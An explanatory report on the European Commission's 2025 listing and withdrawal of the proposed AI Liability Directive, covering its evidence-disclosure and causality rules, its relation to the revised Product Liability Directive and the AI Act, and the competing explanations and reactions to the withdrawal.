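# The European Commission's Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive in 2025, and the Reactions

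## What the directive would have changed, and where it stood in January 2025

The AI Liability Directive (AILD) was a proposed European Union law on compensation for people harmed by artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the proposal on 28 September 2022. It concerned non-contractual civil liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm when no contract between the parties covers it. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in February 2025 and withdrew it in October 2025.

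EU laws usually begin with a proposal from the Commission. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can then amend it and must both agree on the final text. If the law is a directive, each member state must then write its content into national law, a step called transposition. The AILD would have given governments two years to do this and would have covered only damage that occurred after that period.

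### The problem of proof

Claims for harm outside a contract usually rest on fault. The injured person has to prove that the defendant acted negligently or intentionally, that damage occurred, and that the fault caused it. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) started from the view that AI makes the causal link unusually hard to prove. When a company's AI system is opaque, the victim has to show how a particular mistake by the company led to a particular output. The company often holds the evidence and the up-front costs can be very high, so the Commission expected that some victims would never sue.

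The Commission also argued that the directive would help business. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, making it the one named most often. The Commission feared that member states would each amend their own laws differently, and it estimated that common rules would add roughly €500 million to €1.1 billion in market value. That estimate deserves some caution. Cristina Frattone notes in *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, that critics thought the proposal lacked robust empirical foundations.

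### Getting at the evidence

Article 3 would have let national courts order the disclosure of evidence about a specific "high-risk" AI system suspected of causing damage. High-risk is a category in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI safety and transparency. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) on the proposal gave AI recruitment services as one example where victims would need this evidence.

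A person could ask for an order before suing anyone, but only after the system's provider or user had refused a request for the evidence. The person also needed enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. During a lawsuit, the claimant could obtain evidence from a company outside the suit only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. Courts could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and had to take trade secrets into account, for instance by restricting who could see the documents.

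If a defendant ignored such an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached a duty of care, as the missing evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise. Refusing the earlier, private request would have had no such consequence.

Article 3 covered only high-risk systems, because the European Commission did not want to make operators of other systems keep records that the AI Act requires only for high-risk ones. Even for high-risk systems, Frattone warns on Verfassungsblog that the plausibility test could have overwhelmed claimants, who would have needed some evidence before they could obtain more.

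### Presuming the causal link

Article 4 contained the rebuttable presumption of causality. Courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault affected the AI system's output unless the defendant proved otherwise. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

Three conditions applied:

1. The claimant had proved that the defendant breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred, or the court had presumed the breach under Article 3.
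2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had proved that this output or failure gave rise to the damage.

In the European Commission's examples, a court could consider the influence likely if a company ran an AI system outside its permitted area of operation and the damage happened there, but not if the company had merely failed to file a document with an authority.

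A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system could rely only on certain breaches of the AI Act: poor training data, inadequate transparency, no effective human oversight, insufficient accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and failure to correct or recall a faulty system. A claimant suing a user of such a system had to show that the user had not followed the instructions for using or monitoring it, or had fed it irrelevant data. The presumption also did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove the causal link.

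For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only where the court considered it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove the link. Frattone thinks vague thresholds like this one would have undermined the aim of common rules, and courts in different member states could have interpreted it differently. For defendants who used AI privately, the presumption applied only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set operating conditions that they were required and able to set.

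The AILD would have kept the requirement of fault. It would have left it to national law to define fault, to determine which kinds of damage deserve compensation, and to settle whether the whole burden of proof shifts to the defendant. Member states could also have kept rules more generous to claimants.

### The two laws that did pass

The Commission proposed the AILD together with a revision of the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive. The European Parliament and Council adopted the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD) as *liability for defective products* (2024). It established strict liability for defective software, including AI systems, which means that the victim need not prove fault. The table compares the PLD with the AILD and the AI Act.

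| | AILD (proposal) | Revised PLD | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | People and companies that suffer harm | Natural persons only | Public authorities |
| Against whom | Whoever was at fault, including providers and users of AI | Manufacturers; in some cases importers, distributors or online platforms | Companies that breach its duties |
| Central question | Was the defendant at fault? | Was the product defective? | Did the company break the rules? |
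| Harm it compensates | Whatever national law compensates | Death, personal injury, damage to property, loss of non-professional data | None |
| Status | Never became law | Covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 | Law since 2024 |

The PLD covers only the harms it lists. Privacy infringements, discrimination and pure economic loss (money lost without any injury or property damage) do not trigger liability by themselves, and neither does damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The directive applies to those who make and supply products, so a bank or hospital that buys a defective AI system and uses it as sold is generally not liable under it. It may be liable if it develops the system for its own use, or substantially modifies it and puts it into service. Manufacturers can avoid liability for defects that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could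 not have revealed, though member states may remove that defence for certain products.

In May 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the starting date by a day, changing "after 9 December 2026" to "after 8 December 2026". Products marketed earlier stay under the 1985 rules. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition*, counted three states that had finished transposition by early July 2026 (Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia) and twelve more with draft legislation, including Germany, Italy and Poland. Austria is almost certain to miss the 9 December deadline. Alex Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November.

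Unlike both liability laws, the AI Act relies on authorisations, checks, monitoring and administrative sanctions, and its fines do not compensate the people harmed. Frattone points out that it gives individuals a right to an explanation and a right to complain to the authorities, but little else that they can enforce themselves. The Act makes companies keep records on high-risk systems but gives injured people no right to see them. Article 3 of the AILD would have given claimants access to those records.

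### A rejected job applicant

To illustrate the differences, suppose a woman applies for a job as an accountant. The employer has bought a program that scores applications and rejects the lowest-scoring ones without anybody looking at them. The developer trained it on records of past hires, most of them men, and it marks women down. She is well qualified, but the program rejects her. Assume that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, and set aside any separate claim she may have against the employer under equality law.

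**Under ordinary national fault rules**, she can sue the employer or the developer, but she must show what the defendant did wrong and that this led to her rejection. She has only an email, and the two companies hold the training data and the logs. How much a court will help her depends on where she lives. Frattone contrasts Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which in 2014 protected a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret, with a court in The Hague, which in 2020 ruled on human rights grounds against an automated system for assessing the risk of welfare fraud.

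**With the AILD**, she would first have asked both companies for their records. If they refused, she could have gone to court with facts that made her claim plausible, perhaps her qualifications and figures on whom the employer had hired. The court could then have ordered the developer to disclose the relevant parts of its training-data records. If those showed that the data did not meet the AI Act's quality criteria, they would have established the breach. If she had already sued the developer and it ignored the order, the court would have presumed the breach.

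She would next have argued that skewed data was reasonably likely to have affected her score. If the court agreed, and she could show that the rejection caused her damage, it would have presumed that the bad data produced the low score. The developer could have answered that the program rejected her because she lacked a licence the job required. National law would still have decided whether losing the chance of a job counted as damage. She could still have lost, but the argument would have been about the program and its data rather than a rejection email.

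The claim could have failed if a recruiter had read the score and then made the decision. Recital 15 of the proposal suggests that the AILD would not have applied in that case, because the system would only have advised a human. This was a serious gap, given how readily people defer to a computer's ranking. Frattone on Verfassungsblog thinks that case law could have filled it. Drawing on the EU Court of Justice's *Schufa* ruling on profiling, she argues that harm does not come from "a human assessment" when an AI recommendation has substantially shaped that assessment. Her argument is reasonable, but the applicant would have had to win on this point before the rest of the claim could proceed.

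**Under the revised PLD**, she does not have to prove fault, and the developer counts as a manufacturer. Her claim still fails, because the directive does not cover discrimination or lost pay on its own. She might have a claim if the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological injury, since the PLD covers such injuries and the financial losses that result from them. She would then have to show that the program was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect. It is far from clear whether a court would consider a biased CV filter unsafe in that sense.

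### The file up to January 2025

Parliament had originally asked for tougher rules. Its October 2020 resolution, by Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems and fault-based liability for operators of other systems.

The European Commission then consulted the public and received 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate. The Commission chose to ease the burden of proof first and reconsider strict liability five years after transposition. It reasoned that the kinds of AI products that might justify strict liability were not yet widely available.

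Parliament gave the proposal to its Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) and made Voss the rapporteur, the member who leads work on a file. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running history of the file, discussions then stopped until the AI Act was adopted. The pause made sense because the AILD took its definitions and many of its duties from that law, but it delayed the proposal by well over a year.

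Work resumed in July 2024 with an updated text, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024). Most of the changes aligned the wording with the final AI Act, such as replacing "user" with "deployer", but a few were substantive. The 2022 text tied a user's duty to monitor a system to the system's instructions. The update made failure to monitor a separate ground for establishing fault, which might have helped the job applicant against an employer who never checked what the program was doing. It also required deployers to ensure that the input data they controlled was sufficiently representative.

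By then the PLD's extension to software had raised doubts about whether the AILD was still needed. Paolo Sasdelli, an adviser at the law firm Bird & Bird, reports in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* that Voss shared the worry about overlap in July 2024 but saw enough "loopholes" to justify carrying on.

JURI asked Parliament's research service for a further impact assessment, which was published on 19 September 2024. The study proposed extending the AILD to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. It also recommended replacing the AILD with a regulation on software liability. A regulation applies directly, without transposition, so it would leave less room for national differences.

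JURI's members still disagreed about the need for common rules when they discussed the file on 5 December 2024, and the Council had held only preliminary talks and collected written comments from member states. Voss nevertheless set out a timetable on 21 January 2025 for adopting the directive by February 2026, according to Louise Freeman of the law firm Covington. It began with a six-week consultation from 3 February 2025. His draft report was due on 4 June, and votes were planned in committee in January 2026 and in the full Parliament in February.

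That plenary vote never took place. Some law firms wrongly state that Parliament voted on the AILD, possibly confusing it with the PLD, on which Parliament adopted its position on 12 March 2024.

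## How the proposal came to be listed for withdrawal in February 2025

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after Voss set out his timetable, the European Commission adopted its work programme, a yearly plan that lists new initiatives, older proposals still awaiting agreement, and proposals it intends to withdraw. The AILD was now listed for withdrawal, which Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) called a "surprise move".

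### What the Commission published

Annex IV of the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025) lists 37 proposals for withdrawal, and the AILD is number 32. The Commission gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and added that it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose another type of approach. It gave no further explanation.

In a footnote to the annex, the Commission said it intended to withdraw the listed proposals within six months, or by about 11 August. The AILD was therefore still formally pending, although Table.Media reported that the Commission had already withdrawn it. *2025 Commission work programme* (Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, points out that a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions obliges the Commission to give reasons for withdrawals and to consult Parliament and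 the Council. In the main text of the programme itself, the Commission invited both institutions to comment before it decided whether to proceed with the withdrawals.

The 2025 programme listed 37 proposals for withdrawal, an unusually high number. Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke count six intended withdrawals in the 2024 programme and one in the 2023 programme. But the 2025 programme was the first of Ursula von der Leyen's second term as Commission president, and her new team had reviewed every proposal left over from earlier years. It judged 15 of the 37 obsolete and saw no foreseeable agreement on the other 22.

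Sixteen of those 22 proposals dated from 2018 or earlier, and four of the six newer ones concerned fisheries or budget adjustments. The other two were the AILD and a regulation proposed in 2023 on standard essential patents, which cover technology that a company must use to comply with a technical standard. The European Commission gave the same reason for both, in identical words.

### The leaked draft

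A leaked earlier draft of the annexes listed the AILD as item 57 of 119 pending proposals. The draft of the main text, which leaked with it, described the pending proposals as files needing "prior attention" from lawmakers in 2025, a phrase the European Commission dropped from the final text. The Commission had apparently been planning to ask Parliament and the Council to move ahead with the AILD.

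The draft listed only 28 withdrawals, with a note that "additional files under consideration" would follow. The AILD was apparently not one of those files. Eleven proposals were added to the withdrawal list between the draft and the final version. Nine of them had been on neither of the draft's lists, as one would expect if officials were still discussing them. The other two, the AILD and the patent regulation, had been listed as pending in the draft, which suggests that someone had decided to keep them and that this decision was later reversed.

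Other proposals moved in the opposite direction, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Leaked draft | Final version, 11 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AILD (2022) | Pending, item 57 | Withdrawal, item 32 |
| Standard essential patents (2023) | Pending, item 43 | Withdrawal, item 17 |
| Financial data access (2023) | Withdrawal, item 14 | Pending, item 36 |
| Ending seasonal clock changes (2018) | Withdrawal, item 7 | Pending, item 61 |
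| Digital services tax (2018) | On neither list | Pending, item 62 |
| Equal treatment directive (2008) | On neither list | Withdrawal, item 26 |

The financial data access regulation would let customers share the data that banks and insurers hold about them with other companies. French authorities had objected to its cost and called for major changes or a complete withdrawal, according to the newsletter *European Commission's Annual Work Programme*. The Commission kept the proposal "despite rumours" before publication, the law firm Arthur Cox wrote in *European Commission Work Programme*.

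It is unclear how late the change was made, because the draft carries no date, only the placeholder "Brussels, XXX". The Good Lobby posted it on 11 February as *Leaked European Commission 2025 work programme draft* (2025) and called it an "early draft". Agence Europe had also obtained a draft, and the description in its *Work programme for 2025 focused on simplifying EU rules* matches the leaked annexes on the 28 withdrawals, including the clock-change proposal, and on the quarters for the planned AI initiatives. That article appeared in the agency's daily bulletin two issues before the one that covered the final programme, so around 10 or 11 February. The newsletter on financial data access, written the day before the expected publication, still said that the regulation would be withdrawn.

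Agence Europe also referred to an "initial draft" that it had covered three issues earlier, so versions had been circulating for some days. The leaked annexes most likely date from the week before adoption, but they could be somewhat older, since whoever leaked them may not have done so immediately.

This puts the decision to list the AILD between that draft and 11 February, probably within a few days. The edit does not show who asked for it or why, and officials may have doubted the proposal for weeks before anyone moved it between lists. Two commissioners have since explained the decision, Henna Virkkunen in the dispute that followed and Jozef Síkela in October 2026, but later statements are weaker evidence of motive than documents from the time would be. Commentators have offered several explanations, which the two versions of the programme help to test.

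### Deadlock between the lawmakers

Taken at its word, the Commission was predicting that Parliament and the Council would not agree, though it did not specify who was unable to agree with whom. Frattone, writing on Verfassungsblog, reports the reason as no foreseeable agreement "among Member States". The Commission may well have meant that, but Frattone added the phrase "among Member States".

There was reason to be pessimistic about the proposal, since the Council's talks were still preliminary after nearly two and a half years and JURI was divided. Frattone adds on Verfassungsblog that governments have long struggled to agree on EU civil liability rules, and that even this fairly modest proposal was therefore ambitious.

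The directive's prospects were poor, but it was not deadlocked, because serious negotiations had not begun after the long wait for the AI Act. Voss's consultation had been due to open only eight days before the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal. The Commission wrote that it had "carefully considered the views" of Parliament and the Council during its review, but Parliament had not adopted a position on the directive.

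The European Commission also gave less explanation for the AILD than for some other proposals in the same annex. For seven of the 22 proposals without foreseeable agreement, it wrote that the proposal was "blocked". For others it noted that talks had stopped in 2019, or that nothing had happened since 2011. It made no such claim about the AILD or the patent regulation. It also did not cite any government's objections, although the Council had collected written comments on the AILD from member states. The sentence about assessing another proposal or approach was standard wording that the Commission also used for a 2012 proposal on trade in wild species and a 2015 one on the euro area's representation at the International Monetary Fund.

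The Commission also kept proposals with much worse prospects. The draft had listed the clock-change directive for withdrawal because it had not been discussed since 2019 and the Commission expected no agreement, but the final version lists it as pending. The final version also lists as pending a financial transaction tax proposed in 2013 and a regulation proposed in 2004 on trade with the parts of Cyprus outside the government's control. Since the Commission kept a proposal for twenty years without agreement, lack of agreement alone cannot explain why it gave up on the AILD after less than three years.

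None of this makes the prediction false. The Commission takes part in the Council's discussions, so it may have known that important governments were hostile. But the Council's position is unlikely to have changed much in the few days it took the Commission to change its mind. The AILD's poor prospects probably made it easy to drop but did not prompt the decision.

### Simplification and competitiveness

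According to the programme's main text, the European Commission judged each pending proposal both by its chances of adoption and by "the policy priorities set for the new mandate". A proposal could therefore be at risk because it no longer suited the Commission's plans.

Those plans had shifted towards business. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had argued in a 2024 report on competitiveness that the accumulated complexity of EU law was holding the economy back. On 29 January 2025 the Commission responded with the Competitiveness Compass, a long-term economic strategy. Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke report that simplification is one of its five "horizontal enablers", alongside others such as skills and access to finance. The work programme followed two weeks later under the title "A Bolder, Simpler, Faster Union". It aimed to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%,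 and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized companies. The Commission equated the 25% target with a €37.5 billion cut in recurring costs by the end of its term. The leaked draft had applied the same percentages only to reporting obligations, so the goal was broader in the published version.

In *What will the Commission do in 2025?* (2025), which presented the programme to the public, the European Commission again put competitiveness first and promised simpler EU rules. Dropping a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue companies fits that message.

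The aim of cutting administrative burdens fits the AILD less well. The directive would have applied in court, after someone had suffered harm, and would not have required companies to file reports or apply for permits. Its disclosure rules covered systems for which the AI Act already requires records. Companies might have faced more lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, but those are not administrative burdens in the ordinary sense. Withdrawing the proposal also left businesses with the 27 national liability systems that the Commission had complained about in 2022.

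However, Frattone argues on Verfassungsblog that the directive would have helped victims more than companies, because it would have changed procedure but left the substance of liability to national law. Companies would still have needed a lawyer in each country. If she is right, a Commission concerned mainly with competitiveness had little reason to defend it.

The treatment of financial data access is the most useful clue to why the European Commission listed the AILD, but it supports two readings. In the draft, the Commission openly gave simplification as its reason for withdrawing the financial data access regulation, calling it "not aligned with Commission's current objectives" and objecting to the burden and complexity for financial companies. The Commission was therefore willing to state that reason when it applied, and it did not do so for the AILD. However, the final annex did not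 use that category. Once financial data access had gone back to the pending list, all 37 entries were either "obsolete" or without "foreseeable agreement". A proposal that the Commission dropped for political reasons would have had to go under one of those labels, and the AILD was plainly not obsolete.

Timing is a problem for this explanation too, because the leaked draft had the same title and much the same simplification agenda, yet still listed the AILD as pending. The agenda can explain why the proposal was vulnerable, but something else must have happened in the final days. If simplification had decided each case, it is also odd that the Commission rescued the financial data access proposal, which it had explicitly called too burdensome.

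Voss told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the reason for the "sudden U-turn" by the Commission "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists" who feared for their business models. Lobbying could explain why the Commission changed course late, which a long-standing agenda cannot. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, did welcome the decision, but that does not show that lobbying caused it. Voss called lobbying only a likely cause and did not point to a particular meeting or letter.

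Together, the changes look rather like the result of last-minute bargaining. The Commission spared two proposals from withdrawal, removed two from the pending list, and settled a number of undecided cases. This is an inference from the lists, which don't show who bargained for what.

### The Paris summit

The explanation that got the most attention at the time involves the United States. Political leaders and technology companies met in Paris on 10 and 11 February for the AI Action Summit, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's digital rules as a barrier to innovation. IAPP reported that he promised his government would "make every effort to encourage pro-growth AI policies".

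Von der Leyen defended the AI Act at the same summit, arguing that it gave 450 million people one set of safety rules instead of 27 and that safety was in the interest of business. She then conceded that "we have to make it easier, we have to cut red tape". Her argument for a single set of rules would have supported the AILD equally well. Cutting red tape was already Commission policy, so Vance need not have prompted her concession.

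The European Commission adopted the programme on 11 February, the second day of the summit, which is a striking coincidence. Its *Minutes of the 2514th meeting of the Commission* (2025) are for a meeting held in Strasbourg that day. The programme was published that evening, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*. It gives a date but no time, so it does not show whether the commissioners approved the list before or after any particular speech.

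If Vance's speech itself prompted the listing, the Commission must have rewritten its annex within about a day. That is possible, since changing a list takes minutes. But the programme was due that week whatever happened in Paris, so its publication straight after the summit is weak evidence that the speech was the cause. The remarks that IAPP quotes are also about AI regulation in general rather than liability.

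The other late changes also fit this theory poorly. A wish to please Washington would not obviously explain why the Commission dropped the patent regulation at the same time and in the same words. It is even harder to reconcile with the Commission's decision to list as pending two 2018 proposals that had been on neither of the draft's lists: the digital services tax and a directive on taxing companies with a "significant digital presence". Both would fall heavily on large American technology companies. If the Commission had wanted to remove irritants before a confrontation with the US, it would have had good reason to start with those, though it might have kept them as bargaining chips.

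Frattone writes on Verfassungsblog that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's future did not look promising even before the summit. That seems about right. American officials could also have pressed the Commission privately in the preceding weeks. This is harder to rule out than an explanation that depends on Vance's speech, but the timing of the summit is not evidence for it.

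## The dispute that followed: lawmakers, civil society and industry

The Commission left the file open when it listed the AILD for withdrawal, so supporters still had a chance of saving it. Cynthia Kroet reported in the Euronews article *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told reporters in February 2025 that the Commission could keep the proposal if Parliament and the Council promised extensive work on it over the next year.

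Parliament divided mostly along party lines. *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the centre-left, left and Green groups wanted to continue work on the directive, while the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the conservative ECR group broadly wanted to drop it. This put Voss, an EPP member, in an awkward position. On 24 February, *AI companies see EU's Liability Directive losing support among EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025), from the news service MLex, reported that the EPP's leadership had asked lawmakers to rally against the proposal because it clashed with the group's "simplification" agenda.

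### Twenty-seven legal systems

Voss called the Commission's plan a "strategic mistake". He told Kroet that a "fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems" would now govern AI liability, suffocating European start-ups and benefiting only "Big Tech". *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit* (Coulter, 2025) reports that he also complained on LinkedIn that individual countries would be left to decide what counts as harm caused by AI.

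Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answered questions from JURI on 9 April. "With a directive, member states implement the rules in different ways," she said, according to Kroet's *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*. She preferred regulations, and wanted the EU to implement the AI Act fully and simplify its existing digital rules before proposing new ones.

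Both of them overstated their case. The AILD would have left all 27 national liability systems in place, and member states would still have decided what counts as harm.

A directive can narrow national differences without removing them. Luca Nannini's *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (2025), drawing on MLex's reporting of the Council talks, notes that Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no comparable procedure for disclosing evidence at a preliminary stage. The AILD would have required them to create one. A claimant in Vienna would still have had to satisfy Austrian rules on fault, but could first have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence.

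Virkkunen's objection would also apply to laws the Commission supports. The revised PLD is a directive too, and Nannini points out that it forbids member states from keeping or introducing diverging rules. The AILD was looser because the Commission chose in 2022 to set only minimum rules. The EESC's *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, an opinion from the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society, accepted that choice but warned that judges might interpret the rules in different ways. Parliament and the Council could have tightened the text, or followed the advice of Parliament's research service and turned it into a regulation.

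Voss's office was open to that. In a June article by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, his digital policy adviser, Kai Zenner, argued for either the AILD or an "AI Liability Regulation". He wanted full harmonisation and shared liability along the AI supply chain, which would have gone well beyond the 2022 proposal. By then the two sides disagreed less about the type of law than about when to pass it.

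Andreas Schwab, another German EPP member, had suggested concentrating on the AI Act and looking at liability again in two years, as Kroet (2025) reports in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*. His suggestion had some merit, because the AILD's presumption against providers of high-risk systems depended on breaches of the AI Act, and nobody yet had much experience of how the Act's duties would work. However, Voss's timetable put Parliament's vote in February 2026, and governments would then have had two years to transpose the directive, so nobody could have relied on it before 2028. Waiting would have let lawmakers learn from the AI Act before they settled the text, but the proposal already gave companies plenty of time to adjust.

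### Does withdrawal make compliance harder?

Nannini, a researcher at the University of Santiago de Compostela, developed Voss's argument in a paper published in October 2025. A company that sells AI across the EU has to assess its liability under each country's rules on evidence, burden of proof and causation. A start-up may struggle to pay for the legal advice this requires, while a large foreign company already has lawyers in many countries and can spread the cost over more revenue. The large company can also enter the EU through a country whose liability rules suit it.

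The AILD was never in force, so its withdrawal did not change the law. The "more complexity" in the paper's title would therefore arise only if national rules diverged further. Nannini plausibly predicts that they will, because governments may respond to AI accidents with their own, possibly stricter, laws.

His figures give it little support. He cites compliance costs of 2.5% of turnover for small and medium-sized companies against 1.8% for large ones, but his source is a report on tax compliance. He also cites research finding that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cut the profits of EU companies by 8.1% on average. The GDPR is a single EU regulation, so an opponent of the AILD could use the same figure as evidence that EU rules are costly. Nannini acknowledges that his analysis is conceptual and calls for studies that compare investment and start-up formation in countries with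 different liability rules.

Nannini cites 1993 work by Viscusi and Moore, which found that low to moderate expected liability costs were associated with more product innovation, while very high costs could suppress it. If this holds for AI, increasing liability would not always slow innovation. The finding does not establish how high expected liability costs would have been under the AILD.

Companies would still have needed lawyers in each country, as Frattone points out, which also limits how much the directive could have saved them. Peter Craddock, a partner at the law firm Keller and Heckman, doubts that the differences between national regimes are so important. He told IAPP, for *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, that these regimes do not usually produce "massive differences in terms of outcome". That is one practitioner's impression, but Nannini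 has no data on AI cases to counter it.

Estimates of the economic benefit vary widely. Zenner cites a study by Parliament's research service that valued an overhaul of EU civil liability at up to €498.3 billion by 2030, more than 400 times the upper end of the Commission's estimate for the AILD. The study's figure is a maximum for a much broader reform, so it is a poor estimate of what companies lost in 2025.

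### What industry wanted

Trade associations asked for the withdrawal before the Commission announced it. In December 2024 the Federation of German Industries entered a request in the German parliament's lobby register for the German government to use its position in the Council to stop the negotiations (Lobbyregister, *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie*, 2024). On 29 January 2025, thirteen days before the Commission's announcement, twelve associations called for withdrawal in a joint statement (MedTech Europe, *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive*, 2025). The signatories included the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe) and the European pharmaceutical federation, so the opposition extended well beyond technology companies.

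They mainly argued that the EU had only just extended product liability to software, and that governments should apply the revised PLD and see how it worked before anyone added another liability law. They also said that nobody yet understood the combined effect of the other rules that already apply to AI, including the AI Act, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act. They expected the AILD to raise costs and discourage investment.

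The request to test the PLD first is reasonable, but experience with the PLD could not show whether people need help with claims that it excludes, such as those for discrimination. The associations also maintained that Parliament's research service had confirmed "the absence of evidence of a clear legal gap". By their own account, the researchers had found that the Commission's impact assessment was unclear about how the AILD and the PLD fitted together. That is a fair criticism of the assessment, but it does not show that there was no gap.

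The associations also feared that the AILD would disrupt contracts in which companies in a supply chain agree who will pay if something goes wrong. The directive dealt with claims outside contract, so it would not have changed these agreements directly. It could still have affected them, since a hospital that expected more lawsuits from patients would probably have demanded better terms from its AI supplier.

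Supporters of the directive replied that liability rules are not red tape, because they matter only once someone suffers harm. Zenner conceded that companies would probably need insurance, but cited the Commission as saying that 85% of products and services sold in the EU's internal market already have it.

On 12 February, CCIA Europe welcomed the decision in *Tech Welcomes Red Tape Cutting Efforts by EU Commission* (2025), saying that it reflected concerns among industry, several member states and members of Parliament. But it criticised the Commission for also dropping the patent regulation and called the whole process "haphazard". This complicates the theory that the technology lobby dictated the withdrawals, because one of its main associations wanted to keep the patent regulation, which the Commission dropped alongside the AILD and for the same stated reason.

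Not everyone in the AI business agreed with the associations. In June the Akademie für künstliche Intelligenz, a German non-profit company, used its lobby register entry to call for harmonised AI liability rules as a way to avoid competitive disadvantages for German and European AI companies (Lobbyregister, *Einführung der Europäische Richtlinie über KI-Haftung*, 2025).

### Would victims have enough protection without it?

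On 7 April six organisations sent CDT Europe's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025) to Virkkunen and Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner. Besides CDT Europe, BEUC's page on the *Open Letter* (2025) lists ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), Enforce, Mozilla and BEUC itself, which represents consumer organisations.

They wrote that most people would find it very difficult, if not impossible, to prove that an AI system operator's faulty behaviour had harmed them. For example, they said, a consumer discriminated against by an insurer's AI system cannot realistically show that that particular system led to the harm, and a welfare applicant cannot show that a risk-assessment system wrongly deprived them of benefits.

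The signatories thought that the AILD "could be improved" and wanted the Commission to start preparing new rules immediately, with no-fault liability as the minimum. This went much further than restoring the AILD, which would have kept the requirement of fault.

The signatories' insurance example also shows how limited the AILD was. Its presumption did not cover the link between the system's output and the damage, which is what the consumer in the example cannot prove. A disclosure order might have helped if the system was high-risk. The signatories had identified a real difficulty, but removing the need to prove fault would not have solved it by itself. Claimants under strict liability normally still have to prove causation, so the signatories' remedy would also have needed rules on evidence.

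They had a stronger case about the gaps in the PLD, which does not cover, for example, discrimination or claims against a bank or insurer that uses another company's AI system, even though the bank or insurer is the organisation people deal with. In *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025), Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of JURI, added other gaps, including damage to professional tools and harm from poor management of a system with no technical fault.

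Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had co-led Parliament's work on the AI Act, sent their own letter to the two commissioners and von der Leyen. They asked the Commission to update the AILD as part of the digital simplification package due at the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. MLex published the letter on 9 April, and its article *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025) summarises their concerns as legal fragmentation and weaker protection for people harmed by AI. The request was clever because Voss and Benifei accepted the Commission's stated priority of simplification and claimed that one set of liability rules would serve it.

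Nannini reports that the two lawmakers made a stronger argument, that negotiators had removed safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the AILD would cover them. If so, the Commission was abandoning part of a bargain. But Nannini cites the civil-society letter, which contains no such claim, so this point needs better evidence.

Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, took the opposite view at the April hearing, saying that product liability and national tort law (the law on compensation for wrongs outside contract) were sufficient and that consumers had enough opportunities to bring claims. In January she had said that many stakeholders knew of no case that would fall outside existing law, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

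Hahn and the signatories were partly addressing different questions, since existing law may give someone a claim that they cannot prove. The rejected job applicant, for instance, could sue under national fault rules, but the companies would have the evidence. The lack of known cases only weakly supports Hahn, because people who expect to lose do not usually sue. But it also weakened the Commission's case for the directive. Czechia had complained during the Council talks that no actual court cases demonstrated the need for a new law, and supporters could offer little in reply except hypothetical victims.

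A study requested by JURI was published on 24 July. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, it concluded that neither the PLD nor the AILD dealt adequately with the risks of high-risk AI, and recommended a dedicated strict liability regime. This contradicted Hahn's view that existing law was enough, but it also gave supporters of the AILD less reason to fight for the Commission's version.

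### Reasons and consultation

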